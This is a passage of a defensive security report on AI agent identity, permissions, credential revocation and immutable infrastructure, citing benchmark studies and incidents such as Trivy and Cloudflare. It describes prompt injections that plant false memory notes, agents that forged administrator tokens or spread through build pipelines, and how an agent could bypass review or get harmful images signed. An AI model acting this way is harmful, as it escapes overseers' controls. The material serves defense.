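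Actions that are each within scope can add up to something the organization would forbid. Suppose the invoice agent may submit payments below €5,000 without extra confirmation. A fraudulent supplier could collect €20,000 by sending five invoices for €4,000 each, even though a single invoice for €20,000 would have required confirmation. A running total for each supplier would catch this, but only if someone thinks to add it beforehand. OpenAI recommends testing capabilities in combination, and gives the example that a command line and unrestricted internet access can together bypass higher-level controls. NIST suggests that the policy engine compare requests with past behavior and refuse unusual ones. This works less well for agents, which are useful partly because they don't follow a steady routine.

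Permissions also tend to grow, and can do so without anyone granting new ones. In another scenario from the agencies, a company gives a support agent broad access at start-up, and the agent keeps relying on old authorization decisions. An attacker who compromises its scheduling component can use functions that should have required a fresh check every time. OpenAI notes that an update may give a read-only connector the ability to write, and advises organizations to block new actions until the responsible person has reviewed them. The agencies would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges. They also recommend regularly comparing the register of approved agents with the agents actually running.

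Some systems cannot limit an agent's access to a single invoice. An older accounting package, for example, may offer only two roles, user and administrator. Kasselman and colleagues allow an agent to exchange its main credential for a secondary one that such a system accepts, but the secondary credential still gives access to everything its role can reach. The company can instead put a gateway in front of the package, which NIST describes as one way to deploy zero trust. The gateway holds the administrator password, offers the agent a few operations and rejects everything else. This protection fails if the agent can reach the package another way.

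All of these arrangements depend on the policy engine and policy administrator. NIST warns that someone with access to the engine's rules can make unapproved changes, and that an outage of either component could stop an entire organization from working. An agent that can edit the rules effectively has no limits on its access. The same was true of the OpenAI agents that forged an administrator token with a stolen signing key. Access to the identity system is therefore a broad permission, even if an agent has access to nothing else.

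### What enforcement prevents and what it costs

Several experiments published in 2026 measure how much protection such limits give. Most use AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents tasks in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office systems. In some runs, the material the agent reads contains a prompt injection. The benchmark then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attack succeeded.

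*Bounded Agents* (2026) tests limits on the types of action an agent may take on a delegated task. With these limits, attacks succeeded in 18 of 609 combinations of a task and an attack, and the task completion rate fell by a fairly small 8.6 percentage points. In 14 of the 18, the attack required the same type of action as the user's task. For example, an agent that has to change a scheduled payment for its user already has the permission an attacker needs to change one. Finer scopes, such as permission to change a single named payment, would stop some of these attacks, but only if the organization knows in advance which payment the user means.

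Stricter rules can stop an agent from completing most of its tasks. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compares two policies that restrict an agent's actions according to where its information came from. Both reduced the attack success rate to below 1%. Without an attack, an agent based on GPT-4o completed 62.5% of tasks under one policy and 33.2% under the other. It completed 83.7% with only AgentDojo's built-in defense, in which a language model reads the user's request and chooses which tools to permit.

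Permission checks also work better with containment behind them. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), checking each action against fixed rules before it ran cut the success rate of 117 attacks from 98.3% to 43.6%. Much of the further reduction came from an operating-system sandbox. Of 66 suitable attacks rerun against a real sandbox, 7.6% succeeded. The combined controls wrongly blocked 6 of 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1%, a rough estimate with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 22%.

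These results probably make scoping look easier than it is. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026), which tests an agent confined by a small, security-focused operating system kernel, takes each task's permissions from AgentDojo's own reference solution. The paper describes these as the permissions a careful author would grant. An organization has no reference solution for future tasks, so it has to guess what each one needs and will sometimes grant too little or too much. Many of the results also come from an old model or a single run. *AGENTCAP* (2026) covers the newer GPT-5.4 alongside GPT-4o but runs each condition only once. The attacks also come from a fixed list, while a real attacker who understood the agent's limits would look for harmful actions within them.

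The lost tasks matter for security as well as convenience. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can push users towards less governed tools. If a scoped agent fails at one job in nine, a busy department may well give it the shared account's password. To keep people from bypassing its scopes, an organization needs a quick way to grant a missing permission for one task, with approval and an expiry time.

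### How widely organizations use scoped identities

Reliable figures on agent identities are scarce. IAMDevBox's *IETF AIMS* cites an analysis of more than 5,200 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools. It found that 53% relied on static API keys, fixed secrets that typically work for a long time, and 8.5% used OAuth. These figures are second-hand and cover published software rather than organizations, so they don't show how many companies give each agent its own identity. They do suggest that a team building an agent from freely available parts will often end up with static keys, which Kasselman and colleagues call an antipattern for agents.

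Before deploying an agent, it is more useful to know how many of the systems within its reach check each request than whether the organization has adopted zero trust. NIST describes zero trust as a set of principles rather than a single architecture, and expects most organizations to run it alongside older perimeter defenses. A survey that asks companies whether they have adopted it would therefore reveal little, since a company could truthfully answer yes after applying it to its e-mail but not its backup store.

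Comparing breaches at companies with and without zero trust has a similar weakness. Companies that invest in it probably also spend more on patching and monitoring, so a lower breach rate would not show which of these helped. The Hugging Face intrusion provides more direct evidence, though it is only one case. The same attackers encountered both loose and tight access within a few days, and they got much further where access was loose.

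### What the standards have not settled

The non-binding concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes a NIST project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. The project would build example systems in NIST's laboratories from commercially available products and produce a practice guide to copying them. The candidate standards include OAuth, SPIFFE and MCP, along with one for creating and removing accounts across many systems and another for writing detailed access policies. The project would cover how to tell agents from people, authorize agents, link them to the users they act for, log their actions and track where their prompts and data came from.

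The paper is most useful for the questions it leaves open. One is how to establish least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do. A benchmark's reference solution removes this problem by showing what the task requires. Another is how to prevent an agent from combining sources it may read into an answer its user should not see. For example, travel bookings and meeting calendars could together reveal a planned merger, even if neither does alone. Checking each source separately would not catch this.

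Booth and colleagues also ask how an agent might convey the intent behind an action. A policy engine could use that information to distinguish paying an invoice from renewing a subscription. An agent's stated reason can help a reviewer, but it is not a safe basis for granting access because it comes from the same model that may be mistaken or manipulated. It is also undecided whether an agent's identity information should change with each task or stay fixed. Changing it ties each permission to a purpose, while keeping it fixed makes it easier to follow one agent's behavior over months.

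The paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In the program for a November 2026 conference session, one of the paper's four authors still described the demonstration project as planned (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). The IETF has moved somewhat further. One of its working groups adopted the draft by Kasselman and colleagues, and by September 2026 had replaced it with its own version. Other proposals fill in details. McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing standards still lack a consistent way to record who is acting for whom. Carleton (2026), of Anthropic, proposes in *Workload Authorization Grant* that platforms hosting many agents give each one an identifier that they never reassign, so that a new agent would not inherit permissions that someone forgot to remove from an old one.

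While this work continues, an organization can already give each agent its own identity, issue short-lived tokens for one system at a time, and enforce limits in the systems that hold money or data. No standard method is available yet for deriving the right scopes from a plain-language request, so people have to set them, and each new kind of task adds to that work. Supporting agents from outside the organization will take longer. Booth and colleagues exclude untrusted external agents from the first phase of the project, so that phase would not help a gym whose customer sends an AI assistant to rearrange the waiting list.

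## Replacing and revoking credentials at scale

A token that expires after 60 seconds rarely needs replacing. But short-lived tokens depend on longer-lived credentials, such as the runtime's private key and the key that signs the tokens. Many organizations also have passwords and API keys with no expiry date. If one of these leaks, somebody has to revoke it. A serious intrusion may require a mass rotation, like the one at Hugging Face that eventually covered every credential.

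### Stopping an agent does not revoke its authority

Suppose the invoice agent starts paying the wrong suppliers and an operator kills its process. The agent stops, but anyone with a copy of its tokens can still use them. If the operator instead revokes the tokens and leaves the process running, payments already in the bank's queue still go out. OpenAI therefore treats stopping execution and revoking authority as separate operations, and advises organizations to make sure responders can do both.

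Okta, which sells identity management software, describes a "kill switch" for AI agents. An administrator operates it by disabling the agent's record, its linked application and its authorization server, which stops the agent from obtaining new tokens. Existing tokens work until they expire unless the administrator also revokes them. The switch has no automatic trigger, so Okta advises customers who need a near-real-time response to set up monitoring alerts and keep a manual runbook.

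An agent that has delegated work is harder to cut off. The usual OAuth procedure revokes one token at a time. The IETF's *Authorization revocation* (2026), a draft proposal, points out that this procedure cannot revoke everything belonging to one agent, and that tokens held by its sub-agents remain valid after the parent loses access. If an agent has started 40 sub-agents, responders have to find 40 sets of tokens, probably while some sub-agents are still working.

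### How long a stolen credential stays useful

Some tokens cannot be recalled. Many systems accept a signed token after checking only its signature and expiry time, without asking the issuer whether it is still good. This is fast, and it works even when the issuer is offline, but the issuer has no way to withdraw a token. The longest time a thief can have access is then:

**exposure = detection delay + decision time + remaining lifetime**

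The detection delay runs from the theft until somebody notices it. The decision time runs from then until the issuer stops giving the thief new tokens. The last token issued before then works until it expires.

The formula applies when the thief can keep obtaining tokens, for example by controlling the agent's runtime. A thief who has copied only one token loses access when it expires, even if no one has noticed the theft. The table shows the longest exposure in each case, using invented times for detection and decision.

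| Credential lifetime | One copied token | Thief can renew; 4 hours to detect, 30 minutes to decide | Thief can renew; 10 minutes to detect, 5 minutes to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 4 hours 35 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 5 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 15 minutes |
| 90 days | 90 days | 90 days 4.5 hours | 90 days 15 minutes |

Cutting token lifetime from 90 days to an hour makes a very large difference in every column. A further cut to five minutes helps much less if the thief can renew the token and the organization takes four hours to notice the theft. A team in that position would probably gain more from better alerts than from even shorter lifetimes.

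If the organization can revoke a credential, the time revocation takes replaces the credential's remaining lifetime in the formula. Once staff have detected a theft, a 90-day key they can disable in five minutes is no worse than a five-minute token. But revocation only helps if they know that the key exists and that someone has stolen it.

### A mass rotation, step by step

1. **Inventory.** Staff list every credential the intruder may have seen, along with its owner and the places where copies exist. Searching the code is not enough. In GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), 28% of the incidents inside organizations involved secrets found only in chat, ticketing and similar tools. GitGuardian sells software for finding leaked secrets.
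2. **Map what depends on what.** For each credential, staff record which programs use it and which other credentials it can read or create.
3. **Cut off the intruder.** They end the intruder's sessions, disable the accounts it uses and close its way in. They also revoke any exposed credential that can read the secret store (the service where programs fetch their passwords and keys) or create new credentials. Some services will stop working.
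4. **Issue replacements.** They do this from a machine the intruder could not have reached, and put the new credentials where no old credential can read them.
5. **Switch services over.** Each program loads its new credential, and staff check the logs to confirm that the program is using it.
6. **Revoke the remaining old credentials.** This includes the ones that nobody seems to use.
7. **Verify that they fail.** Staff try the old credentials and expect a refusal. They also watch for refused attempts by others, which may come from the intruder or from a service that everyone forgot.

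In routine rotation, the old and new credentials usually both work for a while so that nothing breaks during the change. During an intrusion, this overlap gives the intruder more time. Staff then have to replace the most powerful credentials without an overlap and accept the interruption, but they can keep a short overlap for credentials that give little access.

The supplier's tools also affect how much has to stop when credentials are revoked. Emergency controls at GitHub, the code-hosting service, used to apply to all of a user's credentials at once. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026) announced a change that lets administrators revoke, for example, every personal access token but leave the keys that people use to log in from their own machines. Responders have less reason to hesitate when they can disable only the credentials they suspect.

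### The work in replacing 5,000 credentials

Suppose an organization has 5,000 credentials to replace, and each takes a person 20 minutes to reissue, switch over and check. The work would take about 1,667 hours, or roughly four weeks of eight-hour workdays for ten people. To finish in four hours, each person would have to replace a credential about every 29 seconds.

Replacing thousands of credentials quickly requires automation, but those that scripts can't handle can still take a long time. If scripts replace 98% of 5,000 credentials, and the other 100 take two hours each because nobody knows what depends on them, a team of ten still needs 20 hours. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the inventory and the dependency map, which staff can prepare before anything goes wrong.

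The 20 minutes are an assumption, and the true figure varies widely between organizations. A team can estimate its own by timing the rotation of about 50 randomly chosen credentials. The sample should be random because people who choose which credentials to rotate will tend to pick the easy ones.

### Trivy: replacing secrets while a thief may still be reading them

A thief whose stolen credential can read the secret store can also read every replacement that staff put there before revoking that credential. If a team replaces 300 credentials at an even pace over three days and revokes the stolen one at the end, the thief can read all 300 replacements. Revoking it after the first day reduces that number to 100, and revoking it before issuing any replacements reduces it to zero, with about the same amount of work in each case.

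This may have happened to Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. Many companies run Trivy automatically in build systems that also hold the credentials for publishing their software and accessing their cloud accounts.

In late February 2026, an attacker exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's GitHub project and stole a privileged token belonging to the service account aqua-bot. ARMO, a security vendor, attributes the theft to an autonomous AI agent named hackerbot-claw. *20 Days Later* (Proulx, 2026) reports that a different account stole the token on 27 February and that hackerbot-claw tested it the next day. At least 33 automated workflows across Aqua's projects used that one token.

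Aqua disclosed the breach on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it did not revoke all the old ones at the same time. GitHub's advisory on the later attack, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026), describes the rotation as "not atomic" and as lasting a few days. During that time, the attacker could have used a still-valid token to read the new secrets.

On 19 March the attackers returned with working credentials. They published a malicious version of Trivy and altered two add-ons that run it inside GitHub's build service. The altered add-ons stole credentials from the machines they ran on and then ran the normal scan, so users saw the output they expected. More than 10,000 workflows refer to one of those add-ons, trivy-action, though not all ran it while it was compromised. The malicious version of Trivy was available for about three hours, and the altered trivy-action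 for about twelve.

Even then, the attackers still had access. On 22 March they published two more malicious versions through Docker Hub, a service that distributes container images, using credentials for it they had stolen separately. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), they also made some of the company's internal code public that day.

Nobody has proved that the attackers read the replacements. The advisory presents it as a possibility, while according to Aqua's timeline they kept access through credentials that the rotation missed. Proulx still considered the question open on 20 March. One scheduled Trivy-related job had failed six times in a row around 28 February and then started working again, which suggested that Aqua had replaced the aqua-bot token early on. If so, the attackers came back by some other means, even though Aqua had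 replaced the credential it knew they had stolen.

If the attackers read new secrets, Aqua issued them too early. If they used old ones, Aqua's inventory was incomplete or it had not checked that every old credential had stopped working. Proulx found another possible gap of this kind. The malicious release had exposed a key that Aqua used to sign some of its software packages and had not replaced since creating it in 2019.

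Trivy's users then had to rotate their own credentials. Aqua told anyone who might have run a compromised version to treat every secret it could access as exposed. Microsoft (2026) observed the campaign spreading to Checkmarx's KICS, another code scanner, on 23 March and to LiteLLM, which developers use to connect their software to language models, on 24 March.

#### The one tag that survived

The attackers pointed 76 of trivy-action's 77 version tags at malicious code. A tag is a label for one particular state of the code, and by default anyone with write access can point it at different code. A company that had requested the same version for years therefore received the malicious code.

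The exception was version 0.35.0, which Aqua published shortly after turning on GitHub's immutable releases on 4 March. That setting prevents later changes to a published version, and according to the advisory, it protected the tag. Aqua's blog post gives the same explanation in one place, but elsewhere it suggests that the attackers left the tag alone because it already pointed to the code they were using as their base. The attackers may therefore never have tried to change it.

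Immutability also hindered the repair, because it protects whatever a version contains when it is locked. GitHub had come to treat the altered tags as immutable releases, so the maintainers could not recreate them under their old names and had to publish replacements with a "v" prefix.

### Cloudflare: four credentials out of thousands

Cloudflare, which runs a large network for delivering and protecting websites, had a much smaller gap in its rotation. In October 2023 an attacker broke into Okta, which Cloudflare used to manage logins, and obtained thousands of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare meant to replace them all but missed one service token and three service accounts because staff wrongly believed nobody was using them, as Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas acknowledge in *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*.

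An unused credential is the easiest kind to revoke, since nothing should break. If something does break, staff have learned that the credential was in use. A credential that seems unused should therefore be among the first revoked in a rotation, rather than left out as Cloudflare's four were.

The intruder began trying the credentials on 14 November, 27 days after the Okta breach, and was soon reading Cloudflare's internal wiki and bug tracker, including pages about replacing secrets and about the company's response to the Okta breach. It also created an ordinary-looking user account, which would have kept working even if Cloudflare had disabled the stolen service account. A one-hour token copied in October would have expired almost four weeks before the intruder first tried it, but a 90-day token would have stayed valid until January.

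An automated alert reached Cloudflare's security team at 16:00 on 23 November, two minutes after the intruder had added the service account to an administrators' group. Staff disabled the service account at 16:35 and the intruder's own account at 17:23. But the intruder had also installed remote-control software on a server, and revoking the credentials did not stop that program, which was already running. The last known activity came at 10:44 the next morning, about 18 hours after staff disabled the first account.

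Cloudflare then replaced every production credential, more than 5,000, as part of a project called Code Red, which ran from 27 November to 5 January and occupied "a large part" of its technical staff. During the project, staff also examined 4,893 systems and reinstalled every machine in the company's global network, so the 40 days don't show how long the rotation took. Prince and colleagues give neither a headcount nor a separate time for the credentials. Missing four credentials led to a project that was the company's highest priority for more than a month.

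Cloudflare chose to go that far as a precaution. The intruder never reached customer data or the global network, which Prince and colleagues credit to access controls, firewall rules and physical security keys. Because access was tightly scoped, the company had time to complete a slow rotation safely.

### Leaked secrets that still work

Many organizations seem unable to replace even credentials that are already public. GitGuardian searches public code on GitHub for secrets and tests whether they still work. In January 2026 it retested secrets that had been valid when they leaked in 2022, and more than 64% still worked, down from nearly 70% a year earlier. Owners seem to have disabled only about one in twelve of the working secrets during that year.

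Newer leaked secrets are more likely to still work, as one would expect, since their owners have had less time to revoke them. GitGuardian found that 66% of the valid secrets from 2023 still worked, compared with 70% of those from 2024 and 77% of those from 2025.

GitGuardian says teams leave leaked secrets in place because replacing them risks an outage. That is plausible, but GitGuardian sells tools to manage secrets and so has a commercial interest in this explanation. The figures show only that the secrets still work. Some presumably belong to hobby projects or abandoned test accounts whose owners never learned of the leak. The sample also covers only secrets that GitGuardian can test automatically, so the share of business-critical credentials that still work could be higher or lower.

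Agents are adding to the number of leaked credentials. In 2025, the Model Context Protocol's first full year, GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in the protocol's public configuration files and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked. Users who follow some official setup guides put a key directly into such a file, and some then publish the file along with their code.

Deleting an exposed file does not revoke the credentials in it. GitGuardian also found secrets in self-hosted code repositories and container registries that their owners had accidentally left open to the internet. Some owners closed access within weeks, but in several cases the exposed credentials kept working.

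### What rotation can break

Organizations have reason to fear that replacing credentials will cause an outage. On 21 March 2025, engineers at Cloudflare were replacing the credentials that its storage service, R2, uses to reach the underlying disks. They left an option out of a command, so the new credentials went to a development copy of the service. They then deleted the old credentials, which the live service was still using. For 1 hour and 7 minutes, all writes to R2 and about 35% of reads failed.

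According to Cloudflare's timeline, engineers removed the old credentials at 20:37 and the first signs of trouble appeared at 21:38, so a quick test after the deletion might have found nothing wrong. Checking beforehand which credentials the live service was presenting would have been more reliable, so switching to the new credentials and revoking the old ones need to be separate steps.

Some credentials are so widespread that their owner can't revoke them quickly without hurting its own customers. In April 2026, after attackers compromised a developer tool called Axios, OpenAI decided to replace the certificate that proves its Mac applications are genuine. OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026), published on 10 April, gave users until 8 May to update. After a later attack through another developer tool, OpenAI set 12 June as the date for fully revoking its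 previous certificate. According to OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack*, macOS would then block new downloads and launches of applications signed with that certificate.

OpenAI found no sign that anyone had misused its certificates, so a few weeks' delay was reasonable. If it had found evidence of misuse, it would have had to choose between breaking its customers' applications and letting an attacker sign software in its name. Automation at OpenAI would not have removed that choice, because customers have to install the update.

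### Depending on the issuer

Short-lived credentials reduce the need for emergency rotation, but programs then rely constantly on the issuer. A thousand agents that each need a token for a single system make about 1,000 renewal requests an hour if tokens last an hour, and 12,000 if they last five minutes. If the issuer fails, all the agents with five-minute tokens lose access within five minutes, while those with one-hour tokens have half an hour left on average.

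Hartman and Desai describe one such failure in *Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025*. For 2 hours and 28 minutes, a fault in the storage behind one internal service disrupted many of Cloudflare's products, including Access and Gateway, which companies use to control who can reach their systems. An outage that long would also outlast a one-hour token.

For many agents, losing access during an outage is acceptable, and it is safer than letting them continue on expired tokens. The people responding to the outage, however, need a few emergency accounts that work without the issuer, with credentials stored offline where no agent can reach them. These accounts should also be in the inventory, because they are powerful, rarely used and easy to forget when credentials are rotated.

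### Credentials that suppliers hold

An organization may also have to replace credentials because of a breach at another company, and it may hear about the breach late. In October 2023, Cloudflare detected an intruder using a token stolen from Okta more than 24 hours before Okta notified it. BeyondTrust, another Okta customer, had reported a problem to Okta on 2 October, over two weeks earlier. A customer without Cloudflare's monitoring would have had to wait for Okta to notify it, and that wait counts towards the detection delay.

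Consultancies are a particular risk because they collect credentials from many clients. GitGuardian describes a breach disclosed in October 2025 in which criminals copied 570 gigabytes from a system used by the consulting arm of Red Hat, a software company. The files included database credentials, access tokens and details of clients' networks. About 800 organizations were affected, and each had to work out which of its credentials a consultant might have written down, perhaps years before.

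Platforms that host tools for agents store many customers' credentials in one place. At Smithery.ai, which hosts MCP servers, GitGuardian's researchers found a flaw that exposed a single token with far too many rights. An attacker could have used it to run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and reach the keys of thousands of customers.

An organization can revoke a key it gave to a supplier, as long as it kept a record of the key and didn't give the same one to anybody else. It cannot replace the supplier's own signing keys or make the supplier investigate faster. Before connecting agents to a hosted platform, the organization should therefore check whether it can revoke every key it has placed there, even if the platform is down and its staff can't be reached.

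## Immutable infrastructure

Revoking the credentials stolen from Cloudflare did not stop the remote-control software that the intruder had installed on a server. To remove such software, staff have to either find it and anything else the intruder changed, or replace the server. With immutable infrastructure, staff normally make changes by replacing servers, so they have plenty of practice before an emergency.

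### Repairing a server or replacing it

Organizations have traditionally kept servers for years, repairing and updating them while they run. In *Trash Your Servers and Burn Your Code*, Chad Fowler (2013) described how such servers decay. Someone edits a configuration file during an outage and never records the change. A scheduled job does something essential that only one person knows about. Eventually nobody fully understands the server, and staff are afraid to update or replace it. Fowler's team at the software company 6Wunderkinder had spent four months moving to a method in which automation builds a new server for every change and the team discards the old one.

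Another option is to let software correct a running server. *Configuration Synchronization* (2013), an article on the website of the software developer Martin Fowler, describes tools that repeatedly apply a central specification and undo other changes. But *Phoenix Server* (2012), on the same site, notes that these tools correct only the settings they are configured to manage. If a tool manages only the firewall and an intruder adds a scheduled job, the job stays. A server built from scratch won't contain the job, because nothing in its definition creates it.

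*Immutable Server* (2013) goes further and advises against changing a server at all once it is running, since every change carries some risk. These early articles were about reliability rather than security. Immutability helps security mostly because any change to a running server is suspicious when nobody has a legitimate reason to make one.

### From a proposed change to a running server

Suppose a company runs its payment service on 40 servers and needs to install a security update. A developer edits the servers' definition, a set of text files listing the operating system, programs and settings. The files are in version control, which records every change and its author. NIST's *Software Supply Chain Security in DevSecOps CI/CD Pipelines* (2024) treats write access to version control as high risk and recommends that a second developer review each change before it takes effect.

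A build service turns the approved definition into an image and tests it. The service should take nothing directly from the developer's computer, which NIST considers too exposed to trust. If the image passes, the company signs it and stores it in a registry for servers to fetch, as Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone (2017) explain in *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security*. The signature covers a digest, a short code computed from the image's contents, so altering a single file invalidates the signature.

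Before a new server starts, an admission check rejects its image unless an approved signer has signed it. A valid signature doesn't guarantee that the contents are safe. KubeDojo's *Module 4.4*, a training course, gives the example of a properly signed image that contains a risky software package.

The new server then runs with its system files set to read-only. An intruder may still run a program in memory, but it disappears with the server. Amazon Web Services' *REL08-BP04 Deploy using immutable infrastructure* also suggests disabling remote login, which staff no longer need to make changes. It recommends moving customers over gradually or keeping a full set of old servers ready, so the company can switch back if the new ones fail.

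The last step, known as repaving in the three Rs, is to replace servers on a schedule even when there is nothing to update. This removes an intruder from a server even if nobody has noticed the break-in. NIST's catalog of security controls includes the practice as *SI-14 Non-persistence*. The schedule should include the machines that containers run on, because an intruder who breaks out of a container onto its host will survive the container's replacement. TechBeacon, a trade publication, reports that NIST recommends treating hosts as immutable too, with no unique data stored on them.

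### What scheduled replacement guarantees

If an organization replaces each node every T hours, an intruder's foothold on any one node lasts at most T hours, provided that the intruder has not altered and cannot use the image, the build pipeline, the control plane (the software that decides what runs where) or the credentials. If break-ins are equally likely at any point in the cycle, a foothold lasts T/2 hours on average.

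Regularly replacing servers limits how long an intruder can stay on one of them, but the intrusion as a whole can last much longer. Suppose a company replaces half its servers at noon and half at midnight. An intruder on a noon server can copy itself to a midnight server at 11 a.m., move back in the afternoon and continue indefinitely. It can also break in again, because a new server built from the same definition has the same flaws. *Highly Available Smart Grid Control Centers through Intrusion Tolerance* (2012) raised this problem for the computers that run power grids. An agent can repeat an attack that worked once with very little effort, so the company also has to fix the flaw that allowed it.

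Scheduled replacement can spread an intruder's code if one part of the build chain is compromised. Suppose an intruder on one of the 40 payment servers takes over the build service on Monday and makes it add a remote-control program to every image. The definition is unchanged, so reviewers see nothing wrong. The tests pass because payments still work. The signing service signs the image, and the admission check accepts the signature. With daily replacement, all 40 servers have the program by Tuesday evening. With hourly replacement, they would have it within an hour.

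KubeDojo cites a real case of this kind, the compromise of SolarWinds, whose customers received malicious code in correctly signed updates. The other links can fail too:

- **Control plane.** As at Hugging Face, it may restore an intruder's programs along with the company's own.
- **Credentials.** A stolen login that worked on the old server also works on the new one.
- **Firmware.** This is software built into the hardware, below the operating system. NIST's *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting CUI* (2025) warns that malicious code can persist there. Starting a new virtual server on the same physical machine does not remove it.

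NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* advises assuming that a system is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy part, even with extra layers of defense. More frequent replacement therefore cannot make up for a compromised build service. The 2025 NIST draft, which Pillitteri and Ross (2026) published in final form in May, suggests taking software for a refresh from write-once media or offline storage. An intruder in the build service could not alter an image already stored that way.

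Even if every link is clean, the replacement interval T may be too long. The agents at Hugging Face spread in less than 13 hours, so daily replacement could easily have come too late.

### Measured effects on intruders and recovery

Kratzke (2018), in *About being the Tortoise or the Hare?*, measured how long it took to replace a node on four cloud platforms. The median ranged from 81 seconds on Amazon's cloud to 10 minutes on Microsoft's. At 10 minutes each, a company could replace 432 nodes one after another in 72 hours. Kratzke compares this with the 99 days that intruders typically remained undetected in 2016, according to a series of industry reports.

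The comparison is less impressive than it looks, because Kratzke timed the replacements but did not test them against an intruder. Kratzke also proposes choosing nodes at random so that attackers can't predict the order, but this removes the firm limit on how long a node can go without being replaced. If each choice is independent, any given node has about a 37% chance of not being chosen in 432 replacements and a 5% chance of not being chosen in nine days. Shuffling the list and replacing every node on it before reshuffling would limit the time between replacements of the same node to just under six days.

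*Intrusion Tolerance for Networked Systems through Two-Level Feedback Control* (2024) describes an experiment in which scripted attackers tried to take over several servers, each running a copy of a small web service. The table gives the results for a service that began with three servers.

| Replacement policy | Share of time the service was available | Average time to recover a compromised server |
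|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | Not recovered during the test |
| Every 25 minutes | 93% | 8.6 minutes |
| Every 15 minutes | 97% | 6.1 minutes |
| When alerts suggest a break-in, and at least every 15 minutes | 99% | 1.4 minutes |

Replacing servers clearly helped, and replacing them both on a schedule and when an attack was detected worked best. With detection, though, an attacker could trigger false alerts to force needless replacements. The results probably overstate the benefit of replacing a server with an identical one, because each replacement was picked at random from ten containers with different flaws, so an attack that had just worked would often fail on the new server. *Don't Wait to be Breached!* (2019) similarly proposes changing applications as well as regenerating their servers, to make a successful attack harder to repeat.

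Frequent replacement also requires spare capacity, as *Economics of Resilient Cloud Services* (2016) explains. If a server takes 10 minutes to prepare, a company that replaces 60 servers every hour will have an average of ten in preparation at any time. If it replaces those 60 servers daily instead, the average will be less than one.

The evidence is thin. These experiments don't show how much faster immutable servers would let a working company remove a skilled intruder or recover from an agent's mistakes. The Hugging Face rebuild doesn't show this either, because the public accounts don't give its duration.

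### What survives a replacement

Replacing a server is safe only if nothing valuable exists solely on that server. Chandramouli and colleagues therefore recommend keeping data outside containers so that a new version of a container can use it, but this also means that replacing the container does not undo damage to the data.

| What remains | How it can bring the damage back | What helps |
|---|---|---|
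| Databases | Deleted records are still missing and wrong ones still wrong | Backups that the agent cannot reach |
| Identity systems | An account or permission that an intruder added still works | Comparing accounts with an approved list |
| Secrets | A stolen key still works | Rotation and revocation |
| Logs | Entries that an intruder deleted or altered mislead investigators | Copying logs immediately to a store that servers can add to but not edit |
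| External configuration | A clean image starts with a harmful setting | Reviewing settings in the same way as code |
| An agent's memory | A planted note misleads the agent again | Recording where each entry came from, and being able to return to an earlier version |
| An agent's instructions and installed skills | A new copy of the agent loads the altered version | Including them in the signed image, where the agent cannot change them |

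An agent's memory and skills (packages of instructions, often with scripts, that it loads for particular kinds of task) are easy to overlook because they can look like harmless text. Suppose hidden instructions in an invoice cause an agent to save a note that a supplier has changed bank accounts. The company replaces the agent's container that night. The next morning, a clean container running a correctly signed image loads the note and tries to pay the wrong account. A malware scan would find nothing because the attacker left no malicious program.

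Erasing the memory after every task would prevent this, but the agent would also forget useful things, such as which suppliers send duplicate invoices. A company can instead let the agent keep such notes but require it to take bank details only from the supplier database, which the agent cannot edit. NIST's 2025 draft gives the general rule to refresh information regularly or generate it on demand, and to delete it when nobody needs it.

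The language model is often outside the image as well. If another company hosts the model, the agent's behavior can change when that company updates it, even though no file in the container has changed. The definition should name a fixed model version where the provider offers one.

Replacing a server can also destroy evidence, because it erases the server's memory and any logs stored only there. Responders who suspect a break-in should copy both before they let scheduled replacements continue.

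### When an agent can edit the build pipeline

A coding agent's job may include changing the definition that servers are built from. An agent that can edit the build pipeline has broad permissions even if it cannot log in to any server, because its changes reach every server at the next replacement. According to NIST's catalog of controls, a trusted component that depends on a less trustworthy one should itself count as less trustworthy. By that reasoning, if an agent can change the pipeline without approval, the organization should trust the servers it builds only as much as it trusts the agent.

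The most important protection is separate approval. The agent may propose a change, but the version control system must block it until someone else approves. The agent therefore must not be able to approve changes under another identity or switch off the rule. A second agent is a weak substitute for a human reviewer, particularly if both agents run on the same model, because text hidden in the code could manipulate both.

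Human approval can become a bottleneck. If an agent proposes 60 changes a day and each takes ten minutes to review, reviewers need ten hours a day, or they will start approving changes without reading them. It would be more realistic to require careful human review for build scripts, new software packages, signing rules and admission rules, and to rely more on automated tests for ordinary application code, although that code can also do harm.

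Approval may also come too late, because many build services run a proposed change's code to test it before anyone has reviewed it. NIST lists this as a way to steal secrets, and the agents at Hugging Face apparently tried it. These tests should run in a disposable environment with no production credentials and no route to the signing service.

The signing key has to be out of the agent's reach, ideally in a separate service that signs images without revealing the key. The service should independently check that each image came from the approved build process and an approved change. Otherwise, the agent could get a harmful image signed without seeing the key. The admission rules also have to be out of the agent's reach, or it could add its own key to the list of accepted signers.

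A harmful change that a reviewer approves by mistake will pass all these checks. The company should therefore keep earlier images, and a record of the change that produced each one, where the agent cannot alter or delete them.

### Organizations that cannot readily adopt it

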